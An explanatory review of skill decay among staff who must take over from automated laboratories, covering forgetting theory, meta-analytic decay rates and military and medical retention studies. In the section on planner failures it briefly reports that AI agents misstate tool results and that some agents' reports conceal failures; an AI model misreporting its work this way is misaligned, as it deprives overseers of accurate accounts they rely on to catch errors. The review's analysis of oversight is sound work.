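# Skill Decay and Keeping People Able to Take Over from Automated Laboratories

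## What skill decay and manual reversion mean

Skill decay is the loss of performance on a learned skill after a period without use. It is a problem in any line of work where people must maintain skills they rarely use. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, name hospital emergency rooms, the armed forces, general aviation, and chemical and power plants. Automation extends the problem to more kinds of work, because when a machine does a job every day, the people who must take over when it stops lose their daily practice.

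Laboratories can run into the same problem. Suppose a robot prepares and measures samples around the clock, and it stops at two in the morning with a few hundred samples half prepared. The two people on duty were once good at doing this work by hand, but neither has done it for a year. They can find the written procedure, and they remember roughly how the work goes. They may have lost knowledge that is harder to write down, such as how a pipette feels when its tip has not sealed, or which steps can be paused.

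The retention interval is the time between the last practice of a skill and its next test or use, here twelve months. Each skill has its own interval, so one person can have several. A technician who still pipettes by hand every week but last ran the measuring instrument without the robot the previous spring has one retention interval of a few days and another of many months.

Researchers differ in what they count as "skill". Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 results from 53 articles, counted knowledge as well as skills, and found substantial loss. Tatel and Ackerman (2025), in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports and included only procedural skills that involve movement. Procedural skill means knowing how to carry out an action, including its movements, as opposed to knowing facts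 about it. One example is drawing up five microlitres without an air bubble, which people can't learn just by reading about it.

Cognitive skill is the mental part of a task: remembering the steps, keeping track of what is happening, and diagnosing faults. In Frank and Kluge's experiments, engineering students start up a simulated waste-water plant by setting valves and heaters on a screen, which takes almost no manual skill. In the simplest version, they have to complete 13 steps in the right order, at the right moments, within three minutes. Most laboratory bench work mixes cognitive and manual skill, and a technician can lose one while keeping the other.

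Manual reversion is going back to doing by hand what an automated system normally does. It can be a choice. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The two technicians have no such choice, but they may be able to use a safe stop instead, which means bringing the process to a harmless halt. Bainbridge thought automatic shutdown was the straightforward answer wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Some laboratory work meets that condition because many samples keep in a freezer, but work with living cells that need feeding at four o'clock does not.

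### Why an unused skill fades

The older explanation is that the memory itself weakens. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike stated this in 1914 as the law of disuse, which holds that habits strengthen with use and weaken over time without practice. This fits forgetting curves, which show performance falling over the weeks. *Recency and Recovery in Human Memory* (Bjork, 2001) recounts why psychologists came to doubt this explanation. John McGeoch argued in 1932 that time itself does not cause forgetting, just as it does not cause rust, and that how much people forget over a fixed interval depends heavily on what happens during it.

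Bjork describes a small experiment by Glenberg and Swanson (1986) in which participants heard four pairs of words, did a distracting task before each pair, and then tried to recall them all. The distraction between the first and second pairs lasted 4 seconds in one condition and 40 in the other. With the longer gap, people had to remember the first pair through 58 seconds of distraction instead of 22, yet they recalled it 58% of the time, compared with 32% for the shorter gap. In Bjork's interpretation, the long gap made the first pair stand out from the others, and this mattered more than how long ago people had heard it.

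On the rival account the memory stays and access to it weakens. Robert and Elizabeth Bjork, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave this idea a worked-out form in 1992, under the name New Theory of Disuse. They assign every memory two strengths. Storage strength is how well a person has learned the thing and how thoroughly it connects with everything else the person knows. It builds up with practice and, by assumption, never declines. Retrieval strength is how easily the person can get at the memory now, and it alone decides whether an attempt at recall succeeds. Retrieval strength rises and falls, and two rules tie it to storage strength:

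- The higher the storage strength, the more slowly retrieval strength drains away during disuse, and the faster it comes back with practice.
- The lower the retrieval strength at the moment of practice, the more that practice adds to both strengths.

The Bjork Lab's *Research* page illustrates the difference between storage strength and retrieval strength with addresses. A childhood address has high storage strength but may have almost no retrieval strength, so a person may be unable to recall it but would relearn it very quickly. The address of a friend visited for the first time this afternoon has high retrieval strength but low storage strength, so it is easy to recall tonight and forgotten in a few days. A technician who pipetted by hand for six years and then stopped resembles the first case. A recruit who had two days of hand training last week resembles the second, and might well outperform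 the technician now but be unable to do the work a few months later.

On this theory, retrieval strength falls because learning and practising other things makes the unused skill harder to reach. In *Loss of retrieval strength may be a function of competition*, a published note on the 1992 chapter, Matuschak objects that the chapter asserts this without empirical support. Other work does lend it some support. According to the encyclopedia entry *Interference and Forgetting*, making an unrelated activity more intense adds little or nothing to forgetting, but making the intervening task more similar to the original one matters a good deal. If this also holds for lab work, which it may not, a year spent loading plates for the robot and working through its menus could harm the manual routine more than a year's leave would. Frank and Kluge apply the theory to process control, and hold that competing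 information and changed cues make operators lose access to a skill, while the skill itself remains in long-term memory.

The two accounts make different predictions about relearning, the recovery of a faded skill through renewed practice. If the memory has weakened, a person has to learn again whatever is gone, saving time only on what remains. If access has weakened, someone who cannot perform a step at all may recover it after a try or two. Fast relearning alone can't distinguish the accounts, because a half-faded memory would also save time. The second of the Bjorks' rules leads to a less intuitive and more testable prediction. If a person once learned two things equally well, the one that has become harder to recall should gain more from the same practice, and might even overtake the other.

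Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2008), in *Accelerated relearning after retrieval-induced forgetting*, tested this on 240 undergraduates. The students studied 48 pairs such as "fruit: lemon". They then tried to think of other members of half the categories from two-letter cues, which tends to make the studied members of those categories harder to recall. They also saw some of the pairs again for one second each, as a chance to relearn them. Groups that took the final test straight after the interfering exercise recalled 31% of the words subject to interference and 36% of the rest. Groups that relearned last recalled 45% and 42%. The words subject to interference had gained 14 points and the others 6, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Their 3-point lead after relearning narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

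This is decent evidence for the rule, but it covers only single words over a single session, so it is weak evidence about manual skills after a year. No experiment can show directly that storage strength lasts forever, because it can be observed only through performance. The theory is best treated as a good account of why people so often relearn quickly, and its claim of permanence as an assumption.

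This is also of limited practical comfort. Bjork and Bjork (2019) explain in *Forgetting as the friend of learning* that a long gap improves what people get from studying something again but worsens their score if they are simply tested. Staff who take over when a robot stops at two in the morning are effectively being tested. They can get some benefit from having forgotten the method only if they have an hour or so to practise it on dummy samples before starting on the real ones. Bjork and Bjork also note that struggling to remember helps only if the attempt succeeds or the person then gets feedback.

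Because memories compete, when people replace an old habit with a new one and then use neither, access drifts back towards the old one. Bjork cites an experiment by Bouton and Peck (1992) in which rats learned first that a tone meant a shock and then that it meant food. A day after the second lesson, the rats mostly responded to the tone as a signal for food, but after 28 days they mostly responded as if it meant a shock. He adds that military trainers see the same effect in well-trained people, who go back to the procedures for their old equipment, particularly under stress. For motor skills he relies on the common knowledge of coaches and athletes, which is weaker evidence. Still, a laboratory that revised its manual method a few months before handing the work to a robot should expect staff who take over a year later to use the old version, perhaps confidently.

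### Bainbridge's argument

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained how automation erodes the skills operators need when it fails. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which she called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The main one is taking over when the automatic control cannot cope. By then something has probably gone wrong with the process, so the operator has to take unusual actions and be more skilled than average, but the automation has left them with little practice. Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. A formerly expert operator who has spent months watching may therefore control the process like a beginner, overshoot, and be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own last correction.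 Knowledge of how the process behaves also suffers, because people retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often, and develop it only by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge based her argument on a handful of studies and on experience of process plants, and she could not show how large the effect was. She also reported a concern, which has gained force since, that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. In the Bjorks' terms, the former manual operators have stored skill that they may be able to access again, while later generations have stored very little. The two problems are now called deskilling, the loss of a skill through reliance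 on a machine, and never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work from the start. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. It argues that long use of these agents erodes the abilities people need to supervise them. It is a position paper and draws its evidence from other people's studies.

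### What an automated laboratory consists of, and how it fails

An automated laboratory is mostly ordinary equipment, with machines to load it and software to run it. Liquid handlers do the pipetting, dispensing set volumes into plastic plates with dozens or hundreds of small wells. Robot arms carry the plates between stations such as incubators, centrifuges and measuring instruments. Software schedules each plate's movements, sends the commands, and records what happens to each sample. Some laboratories add an AI system that uses the results so far to choose the next set of conditions to test. It passes them to the scheduling software, so the cycle can run for days without anyone at the bench.

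*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) follows the human-factors researcher Raja Parasuraman in distinguishing the automation of physical action, of decisions, and of presenting and processing information. A laboratory can automate one of these without the others. Where robots do the handling and scientists choose the experiments, staff keep practising their judgement but not their manual skills. If an AI system picks the experiments and people carry them out, the reverse is true. If both the handling and the choice of experiments are automated, staff practise neither skill except when something breaks.

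Three things can break, and each requires a different skill from the people who take over. The first is hardware. A gripper may drop a plate, a tip may clog, or a pump may begin to deliver slightly too little. To keep the work going, people must do the handling themselves, which relies largely on procedural skill. Some hardware faults are hard to notice. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a component's failure by compensating for it, so that the trend goes unnoticed until it is beyond control. Software that corrects for a drifting pump could hide the drift from staff in the same way.

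In a software failure, the machines still work but the commands or records are faulty, for example because the scheduler crashes or an update breaks its connection to an instrument. People can often still run each device from its own panel. The hard part, which takes cognitive rather than manual skill, is working out which samples have received which reagent and how long each has been standing, when the record may have stopped several steps behind the robot.

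A planner failure is the hardest to notice because the equipment keeps running. The AI system chooses a pointless experiment, or misreads a result and bases the next twenty experiments on the misreading. Mitchell and colleagues describe faults of this type in AI agents generally, without reference to laboratories. Agents call tools that do not exist, call real ones with the wrong settings, or misstate what a tool returned, and the error then carries through the rest of the plan. Some agents' reports conceal the failure. Manual reversion here means that a scientist goes back to choosing the experiments, perhaps while the robots keep pipetting. This depends on someone still knowing the subject well enough to recognize an implausible result.

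When a liquid handler halts with a volume error at two in the morning, a tip may be blocked, the scheduler may have the wrong plate on record, or the planner may have specified more liquid than a well can hold. These faults may look alike, and the technicians have to find out which one occurred before they touch a sample. They have not had to diagnose a fault in this work for a year.

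## How fast unused skills fade

To find out how fast a skill fades, researchers train a group of people, test them when training ends, send them away for weeks or months, and test them again on the same task. The loss is the difference between the two average scores. One experiment may count errors and another seconds, so researchers who pool many experiments divide each difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. The result is the effect size, d:

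d = (average score at the retest − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose a group of technicians fills an average of 90 of a plate's 96 wells correctly at the end of training, with a standard deviation of 5. Six months later the same people average 86. Then d = (86 − 90) ÷ 5 = −0.8, where the minus sign means a loss. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. These labels are relative to the differences between people, so a "large" loss of four wells could matter little, or a great deal if the samples are irreplaceable. If everyone in a group has trained to nearly the same level, the standard deviation is small, and even a slight decline gives a large d.

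### The 1998 estimate

For many years the standard estimate came from Arthur and colleagues. They removed 11 outliers from their 189 results, sorted the remaining 178 into eight bands by retention interval, and averaged each band.

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
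| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

They concluded that skill loss grows with time, and across the eight bands the correlation between interval and d is −0.51. But the biggest loss comes after one to two weeks, and the loss after one to three months is less than half as large. Since skills don't recover through disuse, this is probably because the bands contain different tasks and different people, so comparing them mixes the effect of time with the effect of the task. Half of the results come from the first week, and only three from beyond a year.

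The abstract gives the loss after a year, the longest interval, as d = −1.4, slightly more than the −1.27 in the table. A d of −1.4 means that the average person after a year scores below about 92% of the scores that people had at the end of training. The discussion describes the average participant as "performing at less than 92% of their performance level" before the break, which is easy to misread as a much smaller loss of 8%.

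Tatel's doctoral dissertation at the Georgia Institute of Technology, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), repeated the calculation with studies published up to 1998, but kept only skills that involve movement. On measures of accuracy, the estimated loss within the first week was −0.13, compared with −1.01 in the older estimate. The estimated loss after more than a year was larger than before, at −2.51, but this figure comes from only seven results. Tatel suspects that much of the early loss in the older estimate came from tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people forget quickly and which have little in common with work done by hand.

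### The loss per month

Sorting intervals into bands hides any change within a band. In *Procedural skill retention and decay*, Tatel and Ackerman instead treated the interval as a continuous quantity and fitted a straight line through the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. They separately analyzed accuracy (such as the number of errors), speed (such as the time to finish), and mixed scores that combine the two. On average, performance fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for both speed and mixed scores. These rates are too uncertain to show that accuracy fades faster than speed, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.10 for accuracy and from 0.02 to 0.11 for speed.

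The dissertation, which uses nearly the same data, contains the full equations. For accuracy, with t as the number of months without regular use, the equation is:

d(t) = −0.25 − 0.08t

After six months this comes to −0.25 − 0.48 = −0.73. Tatel gives −0.72 because he used the slope before rounding. The table below shows his values. Its last two columns convert the accuracy figures into percentile ranks, assuming scores follow a bell curve. The ranks compare a person with the whole group as it was at the end of training.

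| Months without use | d, accuracy | d, speed | d, mixed | Accuracy rank of a person who began at the 50th percentile | Accuracy rank of a person who began at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.48 | −0.33 | −0.77 | 32nd | 79th |
| 6 | −0.72 | −0.52 | −0.96 | 24th | 71st |
| 12 | −1.18 | −0.90 | −1.33 | 12th | 54th |

Losing one standard deviation of skill takes a person from the 50th percentile to the 16th, or from the 90th to the 61st. According to these equations, people lose that much after 9 to 12 months for accuracy, 12 to 15 months for speed and 6 to 9 months for mixed scores.

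A moderate fall in the average score can leave a large part of a team below a fixed standard. Suppose a laboratory sets its pass mark one standard deviation below the average score at the end of training, so that about 84% of trainees pass. If the average falls by 0.72 standard deviations after six months and the spread stays the same, about 61% would pass. With the further fall by twelve months, about 43% would pass. Tatel cites a study by de Ruijter and colleagues (2014) in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills.

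The half-loss time is how long it takes to lose half of the gain from training, so calculating it also requires the size of that gain. Tatel estimated the gain from studies that also tested people before or at the very start of training. The average gain was 1.49 standard deviations for accuracy, 1.89 for speed and 2.47 for mixed scores. Half of the accuracy gain is about 0.75, and the line reaches a loss of 0.75 after a little over six months. The published half-loss times are about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 for speed and 11 for mixed scores.

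Accuracy appears to fade twice as fast as speed mostly because speed improved more during training, so it takes longer to lose half of the improvement. If accuracy had also improved by 1.89 standard deviations, it would have taken about nine months to lose half of that at the same monthly rate. The tasks also differ, since more than 80% of the mixed results come from medical and dental procedures. Tatel advises treating the comparison with caution.

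### How far to trust the averages

The rate of skill loss varies widely between tasks, so an average rate is of limited use. The statistic I² estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. After Tatel allowed for time away from the task, I² was still 83% for accuracy, 73% for speed and 86% for mixed scores. Time away explained about 14% of the variance between studies for accuracy, 15% for mixed scores and only 5% for speed. So how long someone has been away from a task is a fairly weak guide to how much of the skill they have lost. The next section covers the nature of the task, which accounts for part of the remaining variation.

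The leftover variation in accuracy loss has a standard deviation of 0.65. Since the six-month average is −0.72, about two thirds of tasks should fall between −0.07, almost no loss, and −1.37, a severe loss. A laboratory that plans with the average alone could badly overestimate or underestimate the loss on its own procedures.

Data on long intervals are also scarce. Tatel counted 493 retention intervals in the main data set, of which 44% were shorter than a week, 29 were longer than six months and 14 were longer than a year. Researchers rarely want to wait a year for a result, and participants drop out or pick up the skill elsewhere. As a result, there is the least data on the months that matter most for a laboratory that has relied on its robots for a long time.

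Most of the people in these studies had only just learned the task. They finished a training course, which might have lasted an hour or a few weeks, and then stopped practising. Tatel notes that few people practise long enough in training to carry out a skill automatically. If the Bjorks are right that well-learned memories fade more slowly, people with years of practice should lose less than these averages suggest.

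Retests can also hide skill loss, because people begin to relearn as soon as they start. Tatel gives the example of a golfer who misses the first putt after a long break by more than two feet, then lands the rest within six inches. An average of all ten putts would hide most of the loss. Tatel used the first attempt wherever a study reported it, but many studies gave only a total. For *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024), Ackerman and Tatel trained 150 people on two air traffic control simulations and two versions of a search task, then tested them again after a month. They found that different ways of measuring and analysing the same kind of data led to biased estimates of decay, especially where relearning was involved.

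Relearning and other distortions seem to have affected the data. Of the 1,352 results in Tatel's full collection, 378 showed people doing better after the break than before it. Most of these came from breaks of a week or less, when people may still have been improving, but 122 came from longer breaks. Some participants had probably practised during the break without the researchers knowing, and others may have changed how they worked. In 16 of the 122 cases, the study measured both speed and accuracy and found that one had improved while the other had got worse. A technician who returns to manual work after a year and deliberately slows down could score well on errors and badly on time without any change in skill.

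Relearning and unrecorded practice both make losses look smaller than they are. Artificial tasks devised for experiments make them look larger, because skill at these tasks tends to fade faster than skill at real work, and they supply about a third of the accuracy results. Publication bias may also distort the results, though Tatel could not establish in which direction. Unpublished studies reported somewhat larger accuracy losses overall, perhaps because a training course is easier to write up when its effects last, but losses grew faster over time in the published studies. Tatel considers this bias too small to change the main result, which seems fair because the variation between tasks is much larger.

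### Why a straight line

Forgetting curves usually drop steeply at first and then level off. Tatel used a straight line, which implies that a person loses as much skill in the twentieth month as in the second. That sounds wrong, but his reason for using a line was mostly practical. Curved functions fitted the speed and mixed scores no better. They fitted accuracy better, but the best-fitting curves eventually turned upwards, which would mean that people regain a skill without using it. He rejected those curves as implausible and kept the line.

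Tatel nevertheless lists a linear decline among his conclusions, which is more than the data can support. With so few long intervals, and different tasks at different intervals, a gently flattening curve would be very hard to tell from a line. An experiment that follows the same task over several months can show the shape of the decline better. Wijlens (2019), in *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, trained 38 beginners to keep a simulated aircraft level in roll and pitch, then split them into three groups. One came back after six months, one after three and six months, and one after two, four and six. Their control of the aircraft seemed to fall quickly at first and then more slowly, and they regained the lost skill faster than they had first acquired it.

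This fits the usual forgetting curve, although six months is short and the groups were small. Wijlens thought that an accurate curve would need more people and intervals ranging from hours to several years. Two of her groups also practised a little each time they came back, which could have made their later losses look smaller.

If the true curve does flatten, a straight line overstates the loss at the very beginning, understates it in the middle, and overstates it at the end. Fitting a straight line to a quick early drop could therefore have produced the −0.25 in the accuracy equation, which implies that people lose a quarter of a standard deviation before any time has passed. Other explanations are possible. When Tatel analysed 71 results for which he had to compute d differently, the starting loss nearly vanished. He suspects that those studies had averaged over more attempts and so included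 more relearning.

The larger errors come at long intervals. On the accuracy line, people lose everything they gained in training after a little more than 15 months. After five years they would have lost about 4.9 standard deviations, more than three times what they gained, which would absurdly make them far worse than people who had never been trained. Tatel did not extend the line that far. He left out the only studies with intervals of five and ten years because two points so far from the rest would have dominated the slope. The equation is a reasonable summary of the first year, but it is a guess by the second year and has no meaning beyond two years, where the fitted data end.

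### What happens after a year or more

The evidence on very long gaps comes mostly from a few early psychologists who experimented on themselves and one or two colleagues. Tatel describes how Edgar Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for two years and 35 days, and then retrained for 11 days. Another researcher, Hill, learned to type in five months of daily practice and tested himself again 25 years later, and once more after 50 years, when he was over 80. All of them had lost skill and regained it in much less time than they had first taken to learn it. These results show that some skill can survive for decades, but we can't infer from a handful of enthusiasts how much a typical person keeps.

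More recent work uses larger groups. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* (Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 medical students from Helsinki and Prague who took an eight-hour course in sewing under magnification, spread over four weeks. Before the course, after it, and again a year later, they were tested on closing a slit in a 6 mm wide silicone tube with 12 tiny stitches. None of them did more than an hour of such work in the year between the last two tests.

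After the year, the median time rose from 28.5 to 34.1 minutes and the median number of errors from 42 to 56. Most of the additional errors were dropped needles and threads. A rating of technique, on a scale from 4 to 12, fell from 9 to 7. But the students had been much worse before the course, and they kept an estimated 76% of their gain in speed, 68% of their reduction in errors and 60% of their gain in technique. Tatel's equations predict that after a year people keep about 52% of their gain for speed, 20% for accuracy and 46% for mixed scores, so the students did better than average on all three measures. The sample was small, though, and the uncertainty range for errors was 25% to 92%.

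About five minutes later, the students did the whole test again. They were as fast as they had been after the course. Errors also fell, to a level not clearly different from the level after the course, but technique was still rated a point lower. Speed alone may therefore not show whether a colleague is back in practice.

Schildt and colleagues also point out that the comparison is flawed, because the students sewed six practice stitches before the original tests but had no warm-up before the one-year test. Part of the apparent decay may have come from the missing warm-up, so the second attempt at one year could be the better measure of what they had lost. The first attempt is more relevant to people called to a stopped machine in the middle of the night, since they don't get to warm up either.

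Ansquer, Mesnier and colleagues (2019), in *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills*, studied retention over a longer period. They tested 107 French emergency physicians and trainees on a mannequin of an unconscious three-month-old baby. Participants were scored out of 100 on opening the airway, ventilating the baby, checking its pulse and several other steps. Four groups had taken the same university course at different times, and a fifth had never taken it.

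| Time since the course | Median score |
|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 85 |
| 6 months to 2 years | 70 |
| 2 to 4 years | 70 |
| 4 years or more | 35 |
| Never took the course | 35 |

Doctors who had taken the course up to four years earlier still had about 70% of the advantage over their untrained colleagues. Those who had taken it more than four years earlier had none left. The advantage dropped, held steady and then disappeared, which fits neither a straight line nor a smooth forgetting curve.

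The collapse may partly reflect how the groups were formed. Ansquer and colleagues compared different doctors rather than following the same ones over time. The oldest group had a median of 15 years in the job, while the two middle groups had a median of two. Taking part was voluntary, and only about a third of those who had taken the course ended up in the study. The oldest group may have learned the course better or worse than the others to begin with, and a single cut-off at four years can make a gradual decline look sudden. It is safer to conclude that a course in rare procedures can lose all its effect within some years, but exactly when is uncertain.

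The doctors' general experience did not preserve the skill. Ansquer and colleagues found no correlation between years of clinical work and the score. The oldest group treated patients every day and still did no better on this test than doctors who had never taken the course. But these were experienced doctors who had briefly learned a rare procedure, so they are a poor guide to technicians who did the same manual task at the bench daily for years and stopped when robots were introduced. There is very little research on such technicians.

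Evidence on skill decay is thin even in emergency medicine, where the subject gets a lot of attention. In *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine*, Oskar, Prehoda and colleagues (2026) screened 1,349 publications and found 37 that measured whether emergency physicians kept a hands-on skill. Few of the 37 focused mainly on decay. Many were small, most were single-institution studies, and nearly all relied on simulators and checklists. Follow-up was usually short, sometimes a few weeks.

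Studies of medical skills reach very different conclusions about how fast they fade. In a study led by Ander (2004), 40 trainees could still use three kinds of emergency airway device a year after training. A team led by Andreatta (2015) found that people who had learned to put a breathing tube into a newborn by practising on live cats had lost some of the skill after 18 weeks, while those who had practised on a simulator kept it for a year. In a study led by Coggins (2019), staff who had no refresher were slower to start a mechanical chest-compression device after six months. Some of the disagreement must come from differences between the skills, but each team also set its own standard of competence, so a skill counted as retained in one study might have counted as decayed in another.

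Oskar and colleagues report that data are particularly sparse for fully qualified physicians and for non-university hospitals. One study that tested only senior doctors, led by Ablordeppey (2021), reported that they could still take ultrasound images of the heart through the gullet seven to eight months after training. It had seven participants, and they too had only recently learned the skill.

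## Which skills fade fastest

After six months away from the bench, a technician may carry out one procedure almost perfectly and be unable to finish another. Researchers usually explain such differences by comparing how much skill people lose on opposite types of task. They have compared mental with physical work, fixed sequences of steps with continuous control, accuracy with speed, and artificial tasks with real ones. Real procedures often combine opposite types, so these comparisons are more useful for finding the weak points within a procedure than for labelling whole jobs.

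### Mental and physical work

In their 1998 analysis, Arthur and colleagues found that people lost less skill on physical tasks, which rely on strength and coordination, than on cognitive ones. Some earlier researchers had expected the opposite, because people can rehearse a cognitive task in their heads while they are away from it. Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which participants rehearsed, so their finding applies to people who don't rehearse, which probably includes technicians whose robots work well.

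Some of the clearest evidence comes from three years of US Army field experiments, reported in *Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills* (Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues, 1985), in which soldiers learned military tasks and repeated them months later. In the second year, 165 infantrymen practised 18 tasks until they could do each without a mistake. Two months later, no soldier could correctly name the vehicles he had learned to name, and very few could tell a friendly vehicle from an enemy one, but they still did quite well on some physical tasks. Over the next two months, scores fell further on most of the mental tasks and stayed about the same on most of the physical ones.

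The third year's experiment involved about 140 soldiers from cannon crews. Four months after training, only about 9% of those tested could choose the right shell and fuze for every firing command, while more than 90% could take apart the gun's breech. Soldiers have to remember which fuze goes with which command because nothing about the fuze indicates it, whereas someone dismantling a breech can see which part has to come off next. The difference may therefore depend less on whether a task is physical or mental than on how much of it a person must remember.

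### Fixed sequences and continuous control

Some tasks consist of separate steps, such as the checks before a flight, while others, such as steering, require continuous adjustment. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer compared the two within instrument flying in a study first reported in 1960 and published as a journal article in 1971. *The Doing*, Gawron's 2019 review of research on skill retention, reports that one group had five training trials and the other had ten, and that both then went 120 days without practice. Both kinds of skill declined, but people lost more of the procedures than of the ability to keep the aircraft on its intended path. Emergency procedures were among the procedures that declined most.

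Gawron describes a similar pattern in a 1972 experiment by Sitterley and Berge, in which people controlled a simulated space vehicle from launch to orbit. Without practice, their continuous control declined only moderately during the first three months, but their performance of the procedures was much worse after one month and dropped sharply again at four. In a 1962 study by Fleishman and Parker, people kept a complex tracking skill almost intact for more than a year.

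Arthur and colleagues list three possible reasons why continuous skills last longer. A person who steers for an hour makes the same kinds of correction many times, and so gets more practice than someone who runs through a checklist once. People may also remember a continuous task as a more connected whole. Finally, part of the difference may come from the scoring, because scoring a sequence of steps may pick up small lapses that would barely change an average steering error.

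People do not always forget a long procedure. Gawron cites a 1978 experiment by Johnson in which people learned to run a conveyor painting process with 83 ordered steps and 24 numerical settings. After 70 days without practice, they showed no significant loss.

On most tasks, the cannon crews' mistakes were concentrated on one or two steps, often ones that seemed arbitrary or that nothing in the equipment prompted. For example, soldiers forgot to subtract a fixed correction of 2.3 mils, a unit of angle, when aligning a sight, and to set two split rings with their gaps on opposite sides when reassembling the breech. Laboratory procedures have similar steps, such as letting a reagent reach room temperature before opening it. Someone who skips this step gets no immediate sign that anything is wrong.

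People can also remember the steps of a procedure but forget their purpose. The crews had to check the accuracy of an instrument that measures the gun's angle. The instrument has two scales, and the correct test is to set one to zero and the other to one mil, level the instrument, then swap the settings and see whether it is still level. Many soldiers set both scales to zero, levelled the instrument, then set both to one. That puts even an accurate instrument off level, so they reported working instruments as faulty. A technician who half remembers a calibration check could make the same mistake and waste hours repairing a machine that works.

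### Accuracy, speed and artificial tasks

Arthur and colleagues found that people lost more accuracy than speed. They had predicted this because trainees often stop making errors long before they stop improving. If a course ends at the first perfect run, trainees seem to have mastered the task before they have learned it thoroughly.

The finding is uncertain. A 1986 review of spaceflight skills, cited by Arthur and colleagues, concluded that people lose the ability to complete motor tasks within a set time sooner than they lose accuracy. Tatel's more recent monthly decay rates for the two are too close to show which fades faster.

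Whether speed or accuracy suffers may depend on the situation. In the first year of the Army experiments, vehicle mechanics repeated six repair tasks after two months, with technical manuals open beside them and no time limit. They averaged fewer than one error per task but took much longer than before. Rose and colleagues suggest that the mechanics took their time to get the repairs right. People under time pressure can't slow down to avoid errors. In a study led by Der (2021), 16 urologists were both slower and less accurate after only six weeks away from a robotic surgery simulator.

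The contrast between artificial and real tasks is better supported. Arthur and colleagues found that people retained real tasks better, and Tatel's data also suggest that skill at invented tasks fades faster. The real tasks include typing, playing the piano and instrument flying, and the artificial ones include mazes, balancing and following a moving target. Arthur and colleagues suggest that real tasks are more coherent, so people process them more thoroughly as they learn. People also care more about getting good at real tasks and therefore practise them more. These causes are hard to separate in the studies. Real procedures also contain arbitrary elements, such as volumes, menu codes and waiting times, which people may well forget as they would the turns of a maze.

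### Whether complex skills fade faster

People who train operators often assume that complex skills fade fastest. Klostermann, Conein and colleagues (2022) write in *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* that following a short procedure seems easy to learn and to keep, whereas monitoring a plant, predicting its behaviour and correcting its deviations takes a long time to learn and might fade faster.

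Studies of surgical training offer some evidence that complex skills fade faster. *Surgery and technical skill decay* (De Andres Crespo, Lykoudis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 studies and named task complexity as one of the factors that affect skill loss. In one of those studies, led by Bonrath (2012), 36 medical students practised exercises for keyhole surgery for two days. Those retested after 6 weeks showed no measurable loss. Those retested after 11 weeks could still grasp and clip objects, steer the camera and cut out a pattern as well as before, but were significantly worse at tying knots and at several moderately difficult exercises.

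Other evidence goes against the assumption. In *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (2000), Sauer, Hockey and Wastell used a simulation of a spacecraft's life support system, in which oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity affect one another. Automatic controllers normally keep all five in range, and the operator takes over when something fails. This task is closer to supervising an automated laboratory than knot-tying is. After extensive training, 25 people took a one-hour test. Eight months later, 17 of them took another, with no practice in between. Sauer and colleagues expected a general decline but did not find one.

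One explanation is that complexity makes people learn more deeply. To control five linked variables, a trainee has to understand how they interact, and that understanding may last longer than a list of steps. Arthur and colleagues give the same reason why people retain real tasks well, since these tend to be more complex than invented ones.

The other main explanation is that complex skills only appear to last, because testing them takes longer. Someone who manages a simulated spacecraft for an hour can relearn during the test, while someone who ties one knot gets a single attempt. Sauer and colleagues also found that when people dealt with complex faults after the eight-month gap, they concentrated more on the main control task and less on their other duties, which the main scores did not show. In a laboratory, a technician could similarly repair the robot but neglect to record which samples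 have been standing too long. The eight people who did not return may also have differed from the 17 who did.

"Complex" also has several meanings, and Tatel analysed three kinds of complexity separately: the number of separate elements in a task, how closely a person must coordinate them, and how much the task changes while the person is doing it. He lists complexity as a factor that may change the rate of decline, along with the type of task, the instructions people receive and occasional chances to perform. A surgical knot is hard mainly because it takes precise finger coordination, while a life support system is hard because the operator has to understand it. There is no particular reason to expect these two difficulties to affect memory in the same way.

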